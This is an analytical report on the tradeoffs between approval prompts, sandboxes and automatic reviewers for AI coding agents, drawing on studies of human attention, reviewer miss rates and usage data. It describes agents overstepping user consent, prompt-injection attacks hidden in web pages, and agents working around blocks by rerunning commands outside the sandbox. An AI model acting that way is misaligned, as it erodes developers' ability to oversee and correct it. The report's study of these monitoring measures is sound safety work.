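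Vance and colleagues also randomly assigned the students to see either a warning that always looked the same or one whose appearance kept changing. Refusals fell to 55% with the unchanging warning, but only to 76% with the changing one. Because the assignment was random, the gap is unlikely to be due to one group having more careful students. The students' attention also partly recovered after a day or more without warnings.

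The closest parallel to the swapped prompt is a 2014 online experiment summarised by Vance and colleagues. Participants saw the same dialog box at four different frequencies, and then the message changed. More frequent exposure cut the share who immediately noticed the change to a third, a decline about as large as the one among Anthropic's testers.

Habituation can also spread between messages that look alike. *The Fog of Warnings* reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which people who had grown used to routine notifications responded less to security warnings. Making the warnings look different, or making people answer them in a different way, reduced the effect. If this carries over to coding agents, forty requests to run tests could weaken a developer's response to one request to delete a database, and designing the approval requests for destructive commands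 differently should help.

### Would developers do better in their own projects?

People heed some warnings and ignore others. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users during normal browsing. Users clicked through 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent websites, but 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates.

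One likely reason for the difference is that nearly all the warnings about malicious sites were correct, whereas many certificate warnings came from badly configured servers. Users also dismissed common certificate errors faster. About half of the clicks past the most common error came within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates, which were about a third as frequent. The errors differed in other ways too, so frequency may not explain all of the difference in speed. Approval prompts resemble the certificate warnings because nearly every request is harmless.

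Akhawe and Felt also found reasons to distrust laboratory results. In a 2007 study of a banking website, 36% of the participants who used their own passwords clicked through a certificate warning, compared with 53% of all participants, some of whom were playing a role with fake passwords. In another laboratory study, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers had both reasons, since the code was not theirs and they were being paid to take part in a coding study.

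The 13.6% catch rate is therefore probably too low for developers who could lose their own work. But even if the artificial setting halved the rate, the true figure would be about 27%, still less than a third of the reviewer's.

The frequency of danger pushes the other way, because every session contained a dangerous command and ordinary sessions rarely do.

A harder objection is that the planted commands were "clearly dangerous", while real mistakes often look routine. In the branch cleanup, for example, only the developer knows which branches to keep. The experiment tested whether people notice an alarming command in somebody else's project. Participants therefore lacked the project knowledge that might make a developer a better judge than a model. The obvious danger probably also made the commands easier for the reviewer to catch. In March, Anthropic found that an earlier version of the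 reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

It's also unclear who the testers were. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in a chart caption in its announcement. Professional software testers may know little about shell commands.

Anthropic sells the reviewer that outperformed the testers, and it has published neither the commands nor the individual results. This is a good reason to doubt the exact figures, but a weaker reason to doubt that the reviewer stopped more commands, since the testers would have had to stop more than six times as many to match it. In a convincing replication, an independent group would choose the commands, and the set would include harmless ones that look similar.

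### What people catch when they are looking for danger

People are much more likely to catch harmful actions when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev, 2026) describes a timed browser game that asked players to approve or deny an agent's commands and warned them that some were malicious. The results cover more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions. In the table, the middle row is the group in Yan's experiment that had to approve every action during a simulated day of errands.

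| Participants | Harmful actions shown | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan's approve-everything group | 7 of 18 actions | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev's players | About 34% of commands | About 66% |

The game's players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, while Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that were also supposed to be obvious. The most likely explanation is that many people can recognise such commands but don't check them carefully when they expect nothing unusual. However, the studies differ in their participants, tasks and commands, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from frequency. The game was a personal project with self-selected players, and its author warns that it was not an academic study.

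The players' vigilance also led them to block many harmless commands. They blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which in the game cleared old build files, 45% of the time. Only 20.8% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the harmless commands.

Even alert players tended to judge a command by its name. They approved `npm run analyze` 64.7% of the time, more often than any other threat. The command runs whatever script the project has named "analyze", and in the game that script sent data to an outside server. The command alone didn't reveal this, but the log just above the prompt displayed the full script.

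### What a 97% approval rate can show

Usage data seems to support the experiment. Anthropic says users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. It acknowledges that most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve them by reflex.

A high approval rate does not prove that people approve requests without paying attention. If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99%. OpenAI's automatic reviewer is a model, so it doesn't get bored, and it also approves about 99% of the actions it rules on.

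A lower approval rate would not prove that people were paying attention. Suppose two developers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. The first refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless requests. The second approves all 10 and refuses 30 harmless requests. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but the first developer's catch rate is 100% and the second's is zero.

Many refusals have nothing to do with safety. Claude Code's approval prompts also cover file edits, and a developer may refuse an edit because the code is ugly. The rise from 93% to 97% could have happened because users became less attentive, because agents got better at proposing what users want, or because the kinds of request that still lead to a prompt changed.

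Response times would better show whether users read requests before approving them. A developer who approves a 12-line script in half a second has not read it. A company could also check whether users refuse risky requests more often than routine ones, as an attentive person would. Anthropic has published neither response times nor this comparison.

It reports that users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of plans, and infers that they scrutinise plans more. That may well be true, but the 39% includes rejections by people who wanted a different design. Rejecting a plan also causes little disruption, since the agent just keeps planning, while refusing a command may stall work in progress.

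The two rates also have different denominators. A task may have one plan but many permission requests. If each request has an independent 3% chance of rejection, a task with 16 requests has a 39% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁶) of at least one rejection. Users might therefore push back on permissions in as many tasks as they do on plans.

### When developers say they look closely

Two surveys from autumn 2026 asked developers how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 people who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some chose more than one answer.

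Developers pay most attention to what an action could change. In the same survey, 76.6% said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% when a request is unexpected. Fewer, 30.8%, said they are more careful at work than on personal projects.

In interviews with Salerno and colleagues, 18 people described what makes them less careful. Several relaxed when the agent ran in a sandbox, which is reasonable because a sandbox limits the damage. Others relaxed because the permission requests looked familiar, there were too many to read or a deadline was close, none of which makes a command safer. One complained that reading requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing similar requests repeatedly.

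Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approve seven kinds of action without close review. Overall, 64% said they often do so for at least one kind. This figure overstates the problem because it includes developers who do so for only one kind, and some routine actions don't need close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

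The 21% is still worrying. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of respondents said they would never let an agent have sensitive data, but that limit doesn't protect the data if a developer approves a request without noticing which file it names.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem with agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not heard of any. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. They did not measure how many prompts each person answered, so part of the association could still arise because heavy users both hear about more problems and answer more prompts. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also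 reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than other developers did.

Wu and colleagues tested 77 combinations of activity and action. In 48 of them, developers who gave their agents more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. They found no combination in which developers who granted more autonomy used more safeguards. Approval prompts may therefore get the least attention from the developers whose agents do the most on their own.

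Both surveys rely on self-reports, and people probably overstate how careful they are. Salerno and colleagues suspect this happened in their own data, in which 33.6% admitted they had become less careful over time. Nearly half of their respondents said they read requests carefully, while only 13.6% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous request. These were different people in different settings, so the gap doesn't measure exaggeration. But a developer who looks closely only at unexpected requests has to notice that a request is unexpected, and most of the testers apparently did not.

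Neither survey shows whether attention falls as prompts accumulate, which Wu and colleagues list as a hypothesis for future work. They did find that developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line lists of code changes, were less likely to let through four kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Those developers may simply be more careful, but Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. They propose testing prompts that preview what an action will change. For the branch cleanup, such a prompt would list the branches to be deleted and show that they are on the shared server.

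## What changes when rules, sandboxes or automatic reviewers replace approval prompts?

Yan's experiment with a simulated day of errands shows that the number of approval prompts removed is a poor guide to the time saved. Companies often use that number to advertise alternatives to approval prompts.

### Fewer prompts, but little time saved

Of the 18 actions in the experiment, seven were unauthorised and the other 11 were necessary for the errands. The group that wrote its own rules chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

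| | Approve every action | Automatic reviewer | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |
| Time per prompt | 7.9 s | 12.0 s | 9.0 s |
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The automatic reviewer removed 44% of the prompts but saved only 16% of the time. The eight actions it handled alone were easy ones, such as adding a confirmed trip to the calendar. The gap between the groups suggests that people needed less than 3 seconds to approve each one. The ten actions it left to people required more thought, and included reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

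The rule-writers averaged 98 seconds answering prompts, about 45 seconds less than the group that approved everything. But writing the four rules took them about 31 seconds, so they saved only 13 seconds overall, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's times varied so much that a study would need roughly 470 participants per group to detect a 13-second difference reliably. If the automatic-review group's times varied as much, its 22-second saving could also be due to chance.

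Yan expects the savings from rules to accumulate, because people write the rules once but answer prompts every day. On these averages, rules would save just over 3 minutes over five such days. That assumes nobody has to revise the rules, but a developer whose tools and projects keep changing probably will.

### Why the rule-writers blocked less

The rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points fewer unauthorised actions than the group that approved everything, and 14.5 points fewer than the automatic-review group (interval 3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

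Yan recruited 19 of the rule-writers late and did not randomise them, so they could have biased the comparison if they were less careful. Among the 94 participants who were originally randomised, however, the gap between the rule-writers and the group that approved everything was slightly larger, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2). This estimate is rough because it includes only 16 rule-writers, but it gives no sign that the late recruits caused the difference.

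Most of the rules postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they were asked about. In this group, 148 unauthorised actions went ahead. Participants had approved 133 of them at a prompt, and the other 15 ran under a "do it automatically" rule. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose to be asked. A "never" rule would have stopped every unauthorised action there without blocking a necessary one, but participants couldn't have known that, because they wrote their rules before seeing any of the day's actions.

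Developers seem to use rules differently. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover interpreters such as Python, which can run almost any program. Such a rule saves far more time than asking the developer first, but it also removes the check from the commands that can do the most damage. Yan's results for time and errors therefore may not apply to the rules developers actually write.

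### When a reviewer only passes on the doubtful actions

Yan's experiment found no sign that filtering out easy prompts made people more careful with the rest. When people saw every prompt, 39% were for unauthorised actions, compared with 70% when the reviewer had filtered them. People approved 46.1% of the unauthorised actions with filtering and 40.3% without it, a difference that is probably within chance.

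The filter also performed better than a real one would, because it sent the group all seven unauthorised actions to review. If it had missed 17% of them, the miss rate Anthropic measured for its own reviewer, the group would have blocked about 45% of the actions instead of 53.9%.

A reviewer that blocks doubtful actions without asking the user would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 necessary ones: putting a promotional email in the trash, booking the airport ride and deleting a duplicate file. People also refused necessary actions, 5.9% of them in the group asked to approve every action and 3.1% in the automatic-review group. Approval prompts therefore have a false-block rate too, which discussions of automatic reviewers tend to leave out.

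The catch rates also depend on what counts as unauthorised. One of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. In the group that reviewed every action, 88% allowed the call, and many of them may have found it helpful. Excluding the call, that group blocked 68% of the unauthorised actions, and the automatic-review group blocked 60%.

### How accurate is an automatic reviewer?

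Claude Code's automatic reviewer works in two stages. First, a model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. Its instructions are to block when in doubt. The action runs if the model allows it. Otherwise, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is rarely needed.

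Anthropic evaluated this design in March 2026 on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff's sessions, 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and 1,000 generated attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overstepping missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage prevents about 810 false blocks in every 10,000 calls, but it also releases some harmful actions that the first stage would have stopped. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were harmful, it would let through about one more of them. Assuming each false block takes a minute to deal with, the 810 would take 13.5 hours. The second stage is therefore worth using unless a typical harmful action does more harm than the loss of 13.5 hours of work.

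The 17% is uncertain because it is based on nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harm that nobody noticed, which a reviewer may also be more likely to miss.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of changes), and the reviewer would treat that as permission for a forced push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but no version it tried did more good than harm. The miss rate was lowest when the reviewer was shown only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

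In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and reported far more misses than Anthropic did. They attribute the difference to the different workload, not to an error in Anthropic's figures.

The March rates are also out of date. In March the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it now uses Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic's documentation now lists more than 40 kinds of action that it blocks, compared with "more than twenty" rules in March. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has since tested the reviewer by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a repository is public. But Anthropic does not say how the rate of false blocks changed, and a reviewer can always catch more attacks by blocking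 more actions overall.

### The cost of a reviewer in a long session

In a session of 500 tool calls, a developer who had to approve every call and took 5 seconds each time would spend about 42 minutes on prompts. An automatic reviewer with a false-block rate of 0.4% would wrongly block two of those calls. If the agent needed a minute to get around each block, the total delay would be 2 minutes.

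This comparison makes the reviewer look better than it is, for two reasons. First, no common tool shows a prompt before every call. In the week of Kiro sessions described earlier, prompts appeared before 15.8% of tool calls, which would be 79 of the 500. Second, the agent has to wait for each of the reviewer's verdicts. In *Shall We Approve?*, a general-purpose model that read the whole conversation took a median of about 3 seconds per command. Two smaller models took under a second, and Claude Code's one-word first stage is probably faster than 3 seconds too.

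| | 500 calls checked | 79 calls checked |
|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts, 5 s each | 42 min | 6.6 min |
| Waiting for the reviewer, 3 s each | 25 min | 4 min |
| Working around false blocks, 1 min each | 2 min | 0.3 min |

With 79 checks, the automatic reviewer shortens the session by only about 2 minutes. It reduces attention time more, because the developer no longer has to answer 79 prompts or find their place again after each one. The reviewer also saves more completion time if the developer leaves the desk, because a prompt would wait until they return, while the reviewer still answers in seconds.

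The assumed minute per false block is probably about right when the agent can find another way to do the task. Anthropic writes that a false block usually results in "a single retry". The delay can be much longer when there is no other way. An agent working overnight might finish everything except the one step the job was for, and the developer wouldn't find out until morning.

False blocks are also likely to come in clusters. If they were independent, a 0.4% rate would almost never produce three in a row. But a reviewer that doesn't recognise a company's own servers may block every request to them, and the session then falls back to approval prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks information about the company's infrastructure, which an administrator can supply. An average rate therefore doesn't show whether some developers spend a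 morning on blocks while others never see one. Claude Code also denies an action when the reviewer fails to give a verdict, for example because its check timed out. A study should count those denials too, even though they aren't misjudgments.

Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions include a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but false blocks alone could produce the same figure. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block. Finding out whether Gusto's denials were correct would require checking a sample of them.

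The reviewer also uses tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for. Each check sends part of the session's transcript along with the proposed action. Anthropic stopped charging for these checks on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans in August 2026. On Enterprise plans and through the API, separate reviewer requests still count as usage, according to Anthropic's documentation, but there are no separate requests when Anthropic's servers do the review as part of the agent's own requests.

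In the tests for *Shall We Approve?*, auto mode's reviewer cost at most 5.5 cents per task, and each task had about six commands. The reviewer cost up to 16 times as much as the agent because the researchers paired a cheap agent with a more expensive reviewer. But at the $150 an hour that METR paid its developers, 5.5 cents pays for a little over one second of work. Token costs hardly matter compared with the cost of a single developer's attention, though they do matter to a company with millions of sessions.

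### Why 84% fewer prompts is not 84% less friction

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use of Claude Code. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reported in February 2026 that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic counted prompts and Cursor counted stops, so the percentages aren't comparable, and neither measures time.

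In the 60-minute session described earlier, a developer spent 4 minutes answering 40 prompts. Removing 34 of them, or 85%, would save 3.4 minutes if they all took the same time to answer. But a sandbox removes prompts for commands that stay inside the project, which are often the easy ones to answer. If those 34 took 3 seconds each and the other six took 23 seconds each, the developer would save only 1.7 minutes. The sandbox might save more time by preventing interruptions to other work, but a count of prompts doesn't measure that.

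The reduction in prompts also depends on a separate setting. Anthropic's documentation describes two ways to use the sandbox, and both contain damage through the same limits on files and network access. In one, commands run inside the sandbox without approval. In the other, the developer still approves commands as before. A trial that adds the sandbox and removes the prompts at the same time can't separate their effects on errors. It would need a third group with both the sandbox and the prompts.

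A sandbox takes time to set up and configure. Anthropic rates the setup effort for Claude Code's built-in sandbox as minimal on macOS and low on Linux. It works immediately on macOS, but on Linux the developer has to install two packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu also need a change to the system's security policy. After that, the developer has to approve each new network address that a tool needs and grant access to any folder outside the project that a tool writes to.

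Some tools don't work in the sandbox at all, including Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers and is a routine part of many projects. When a command fails for this reason, the agent spends time trying to work out why and may then run it again outside the sandbox, which requires the developer's approval. The developer can exempt Docker in the settings, but its commands then run without the sandbox's protection.

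Failures take longer to fix when nobody realises that the sandbox caused them. Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* warns that an overly strict sandbox breaks legitimate work "in ways that look like unrelated bugs". One example is the error "address already in use", which would normally lead a developer to look for another running program. A half-hour search would cancel the 3.4 minutes saved per session over about nine sessions.

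Researchers also need to confirm that the sandbox is running. By default, if the sandbox can't start because a package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it. Researchers who miss the warning could count sessions that ran without a sandbox in the sandbox group and conclude that sandboxes cause no friction.

### Running the same agent with and without a guardrail

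Researchers can test sandboxes and automatic reviewers cheaply by leaving developers out of the experiment. They have an agent do each task once with the guardrail and once without it, starting each time from a fresh copy of the project. They compare the two runs of each task on success, harm, time and number of tool calls.

Pairing the runs removes most of the variation that requires trials with developers to be large. If repeated runs of the same task typically differ by about 20%, a paired test needs about 70 tasks to detect a 10% slowdown, instead of about 850 per group.

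Repeated runs are necessary because an agent doesn't behave identically each time. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 difficult tasks, three times under normal settings, to measure how much the results varied with no change in setup. It then removed the file-editing tools in one test and the shell in another. In both tests, the number of tasks the agent solved was within one of its normal results, presumably because it could edit files through the shell or use its other tools in place of the shell. This suggests that a capable agent can work around some limits and still solve about as many tasks. However, the study restricted tools rather than adding safety guardrails, and with only 45 tasks it could have missed a loss of several percentage points.

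*AgentGuard* (2026) tested a milder guardrail, instructions learned from earlier runs that had gone wrong. Across 100 coding tasks, the rate of abnormal runs fell by 61.4%, while the average number of tool calls rose 4.1%, from 21.8 to 22.7. The agent could ignore the instructions, so these results are weak evidence of how much overhead an enforced limit would add.

### Harm prevented and tasks lost

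*Shall We Approve?* has the most detailed comparison, testing several automatic reviewers on 682 programming tasks from the SABER benchmark. Each task is a legitimate request that causes harm if the agent carries it out carelessly, for example by leaking a password or deleting data.

The paper also introduces its own reviewer, Caper, which judges a command by its effects. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command there without network access, and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which addresses it tried to contact. A model then compares these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

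| | Ended in harm | Completed safely | Refused or paused | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 9.1% | 14% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 19.1% | 26% |
| Auto mode, in Claude Code | 14.8% | 44.0% | 18.3% | 23% |
| Caper, in Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 20.7% | 24% |

Caper reduced harm by 13 percentage points, but it also reduced safe completions by about 9 points. The paper emphasises that "safe outcomes" stayed level, at 66.6% without approval and 67.8% with Caper. That measure counts a refusal as a success, which makes sense for safety but hides the friction, because a developer whose agent refuses a task still has to do the work. Tasks that ended in neither harm, a safe completion nor a refusal (the last column) nearly doubled.

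The tests in the last two rows used Claude Code, while those in the first two used a simpler agent program, so the difference between no approval and auto mode may come partly from the change of program. The researchers also replaced auto mode's usual reviewing model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so results may differ with the usual model. The last two rows give the fairest comparison because their tests used the same program and models. In those tests, Caper led to less harm than auto mode and about as many safe completions.

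In a second set of tasks, the guardrail Caper increased the number of safe completions. The user asked the agent to run a tool that did its job but also secretly deleted or overwrote a file. The agent safely completed 17.6% of the 102 dangerous tasks without approval and 60.8% with Caper. In one case, Caper blocked a deployment tool that overwrote source code, and the agent then copied the files into place itself.

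Both sets are mostly tasks that contain traps, so neither shows how much a guardrail hinders ordinary work, where nearly every task is harmless. The harmless versions of those 102 tasks are a better guide. Caper wrongly blocked 1.0% of them, while the same model blocked 61.8% when it could read the conversation but not see the command's effects. Caper's checks took just under 4 seconds for a typical allowed command, or about 40 seconds per task. If these results hold in ordinary work, developers would wait slightly longer but see far fewer false blocks. The results may not hold fully, because Caper can't undo anything that leaves the workspace and has to block network access while it tests a command, and many real tasks need the network.

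Another comparison tested attacks that hide instructions in web pages and other material an agent reads. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, paid Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With full access, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attack in 19.03% of runs without a reviewer and 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. Anthropic's own models carried out only 0.09% of the attacks even without checks, so its reviewer had almost nothing to stop on this test. None of the attacks succeeded with that reviewer on. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, and the published results don't include time or false blocks.

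None of these tests includes approval prompts, because nobody is there to answer them. A script could approve or refuse actions, but the researchers would be choosing its speed and accuracy. Such tests can show whether a sandbox or a reviewer lowers productivity compared with having no checks, but not how much time a developer saves by no longer having to answer prompts.

Benchmarks also miss how developers respond to a guardrail. After several false blocks, a developer might write a clearer request or switch the reviewer off. A developer who knows that a reviewer is on may stop watching the agent, which frees their attention but means they won't notice mistakes the reviewer lets through. In a benchmark, the task description also specifies what the user wants, but at work the agent may have to wait for the developer to explain.

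## What do usage records show about output and harm?

Unlike benchmarks, usage records show how developers react to guardrails while doing their own work. But developers choose their own settings, so the people and tasks under one setting differ from those under another. This affects all the figures Anthropic has published on output, interruptions and harm under auto mode, its automatic reviewer.

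### 25% more pull requests

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). It doesn't say whether it counted requests opened or merged. It also doesn't say whether it compared these users with other developers or with their own earlier work.

Auto mode was not yet the default on either plan when Anthropic published the figure on 7 August 2026, so everyone in the auto mode group had chosen it or worked for a company whose administrator had. Developers who try a new mode early are probably also keener users of agents. Suppose keen developers already shipped ten pull requests a week and everyone else shipped eight. If all the keen developers switched to auto mode and the others did not, the auto mode group would ship 25% more even if the mode had no effect. Comparing the same developers before and after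 they switched would avoid this problem, but newer models could then explain some of the gain.

The number of pull requests also depends on how developers divide their work. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, turned on AI code review for 18 engineers, and their pull requests more than doubled. The engineers had not written more code, so the company attributes the increase to a change in how they shipped it.

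Even a real 25% increase in pull requests would not show how long each task took. If developers work the same hours, on one task at a time, and their pull requests stay the same size, a 25% increase means that each one takes 20% less time. But a developer who goes from one agent to three could also ship 25% more pull requests even if each took 2.4 times as long. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10% of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

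### Nine times longer between interruptions

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. The comparison covers all Claude Code usage, so it mixes developers who chose auto mode with those who didn't. The article doesn't define an interruption, so it's unclear whether a clarifying question counts as one.

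A large increase is unsurprising, since auto mode exists to remove approval prompts. The time it saves depends on how long each interruption lasts. If a task needs 60 minutes of agent work and the agent stops every 18 minutes instead of every 2, the number of interruptions falls from 30 to about 3.

| Delay per interruption | Task time before | Task time after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 63 min | 60.3 min | 4% |
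| 2 minutes | 120 min | 66.7 min | 44% |

The same ninefold change could therefore save very little time for a developer who stays at the screen and a lot for one who often steps away.

Developers also give the agent different work once it can run alone. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. A run like that raises the average time between interruptions, but nobody knows how long the same work would have taken with permission prompts, because nobody would have started it at bedtime if they had to stay up to answer them. The average rises just as much when the agent misunderstands the task and works on the wrong thing all night.

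### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's evidence on harm comes from sessions that its safety pipeline flagged for review in May and June 2026, among accounts that let the company use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

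Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged as well as how many sessions were harmful. The invented counts below are for 100,000 sessions under each setting and a pipeline that flags every harmful one.

| Invented case | Setting | Harmful sessions | Flagged sessions | Harmful share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal harm | Manual approval | 63 | 1,000 | 6.3% |
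| | Auto mode | 63 | 2,625 | 2.4% |
| Auto mode halves harm | Manual approval | 60 | 1,000 | 6.0% |
| | Auto mode | 30 | 500 | 6.0% |

In the first case, the two settings are equally harmful, but the flagged sessions reproduce Anthropic's result exactly. This could happen if auto mode sessions are longer, which would give the pipeline more chances to raise a false alarm. In the second case, auto mode prevents half the harm, but the flagged sessions show no difference between the settings.

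Anthropic has not published what triggers a flag. If the pipeline flags sessions in which the agent tries something dangerous, whether or not it succeeds, the comparison would be more informative, because the two percentages would be close to miss rates and auto mode would have the lower one.

The type of work could also explain the gap, because several developers leave auto mode for their riskiest tasks. One at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes there. Only sessions that can reach a production database can damage one. If flagged manual sessions touched production 2.6 times as often as flagged auto mode sessions, that alone would produce the difference. Session length biases the comparison the other way, because a longer auto mode session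 has more opportunities for something to go wrong. Anthropic reports that the gap held at every severity level it tested, which makes production work a less complete explanation. However, cautious developers may switch to manual approval for any task that worries them.

Anthropic also leaves out the number of flagged sessions. If each group had 1,000, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If each had 100, the percentages would mean about six sessions against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Publishing the counts, along with grades for a random sample of unflagged sessions, would answer most of these objections.

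### The official setting and the one developers actually use

Many of the developers in the manual approval group had already removed some of their prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users had written a shell allow-rule, and nearly all of them had made it very broad. Of all command-line users, 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node. The share with a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

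Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with checks bypassed. The 25% is a share of sessions, so it doesn't mean a quarter of developers work this way. If 10% of developers always bypassed the checks and each ran three times as many sessions as other developers, they would account for 25% of sessions. Some sessions may also change mode after they start, since switching takes one keyboard shortcut.

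These habits make the official setting a poor measure of the friction a developer faces. Suppose approval prompts take 9 minutes of an hour-long session for developers with no allow-rules, but 3 minutes for those whose rules cover the common commands. If half the developers have such rules, the average under "manual approval" is 6 minutes, which describes neither group. If a company then bans allow-rules because 6 minutes seems acceptable, prompts will take 9. Because more developers write rules every month, manual approval also becomes a weaker guardrail over time, even if the software doesn't change.

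The error figures have the same problem. A harmful Python command in a manually approved session may have run because a rule allowed it, without any prompt, so the 6.3% figure doesn't measure how often people approve harmful actions when asked.

Auto mode even adds a check for some developers. It suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code, so if a developer had approved all Python commands in advance, the automatic reviewer now checks them. It restores the rules when the developer leaves auto mode.

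Companies also tighten or replace the standard settings. Nuro's engineers ban the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletes. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. A study that recorded only Claude Code's official mode would miss these changes. To measure friction, researchers need to record whether a rule, a model, a person or nobody approved each tool call, and how long that took.

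### More code, but how much more finished work?

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) used much better data to study whether more pull requests lead to more finished software. Their data are Jellyfish's records of 718 firms, which cover about 300 million events such as code changes, meetings and completed tasks. They estimated effects using a difference-in-differences comparison of firms that adopted coding agents at different times.

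In the August version of the paper, agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%. These firm-wide averages include people who did not use the agents, so the effect on users was probably larger. The paper also counted resolved issues, which are tasks in the project-tracking system Jira whose code is in use. Their number did not rise significantly, and the estimates ruled out an increase of more than 12%. Firms might have started to put more work into each issue, which would hide real progress, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted time did not change.

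A November revision makes the result less stark. Its figures run to August 2026 instead of March, and Woodruff (2026) describes them in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| After firms adopted agents | August version (718 firms) | November revision (655 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |

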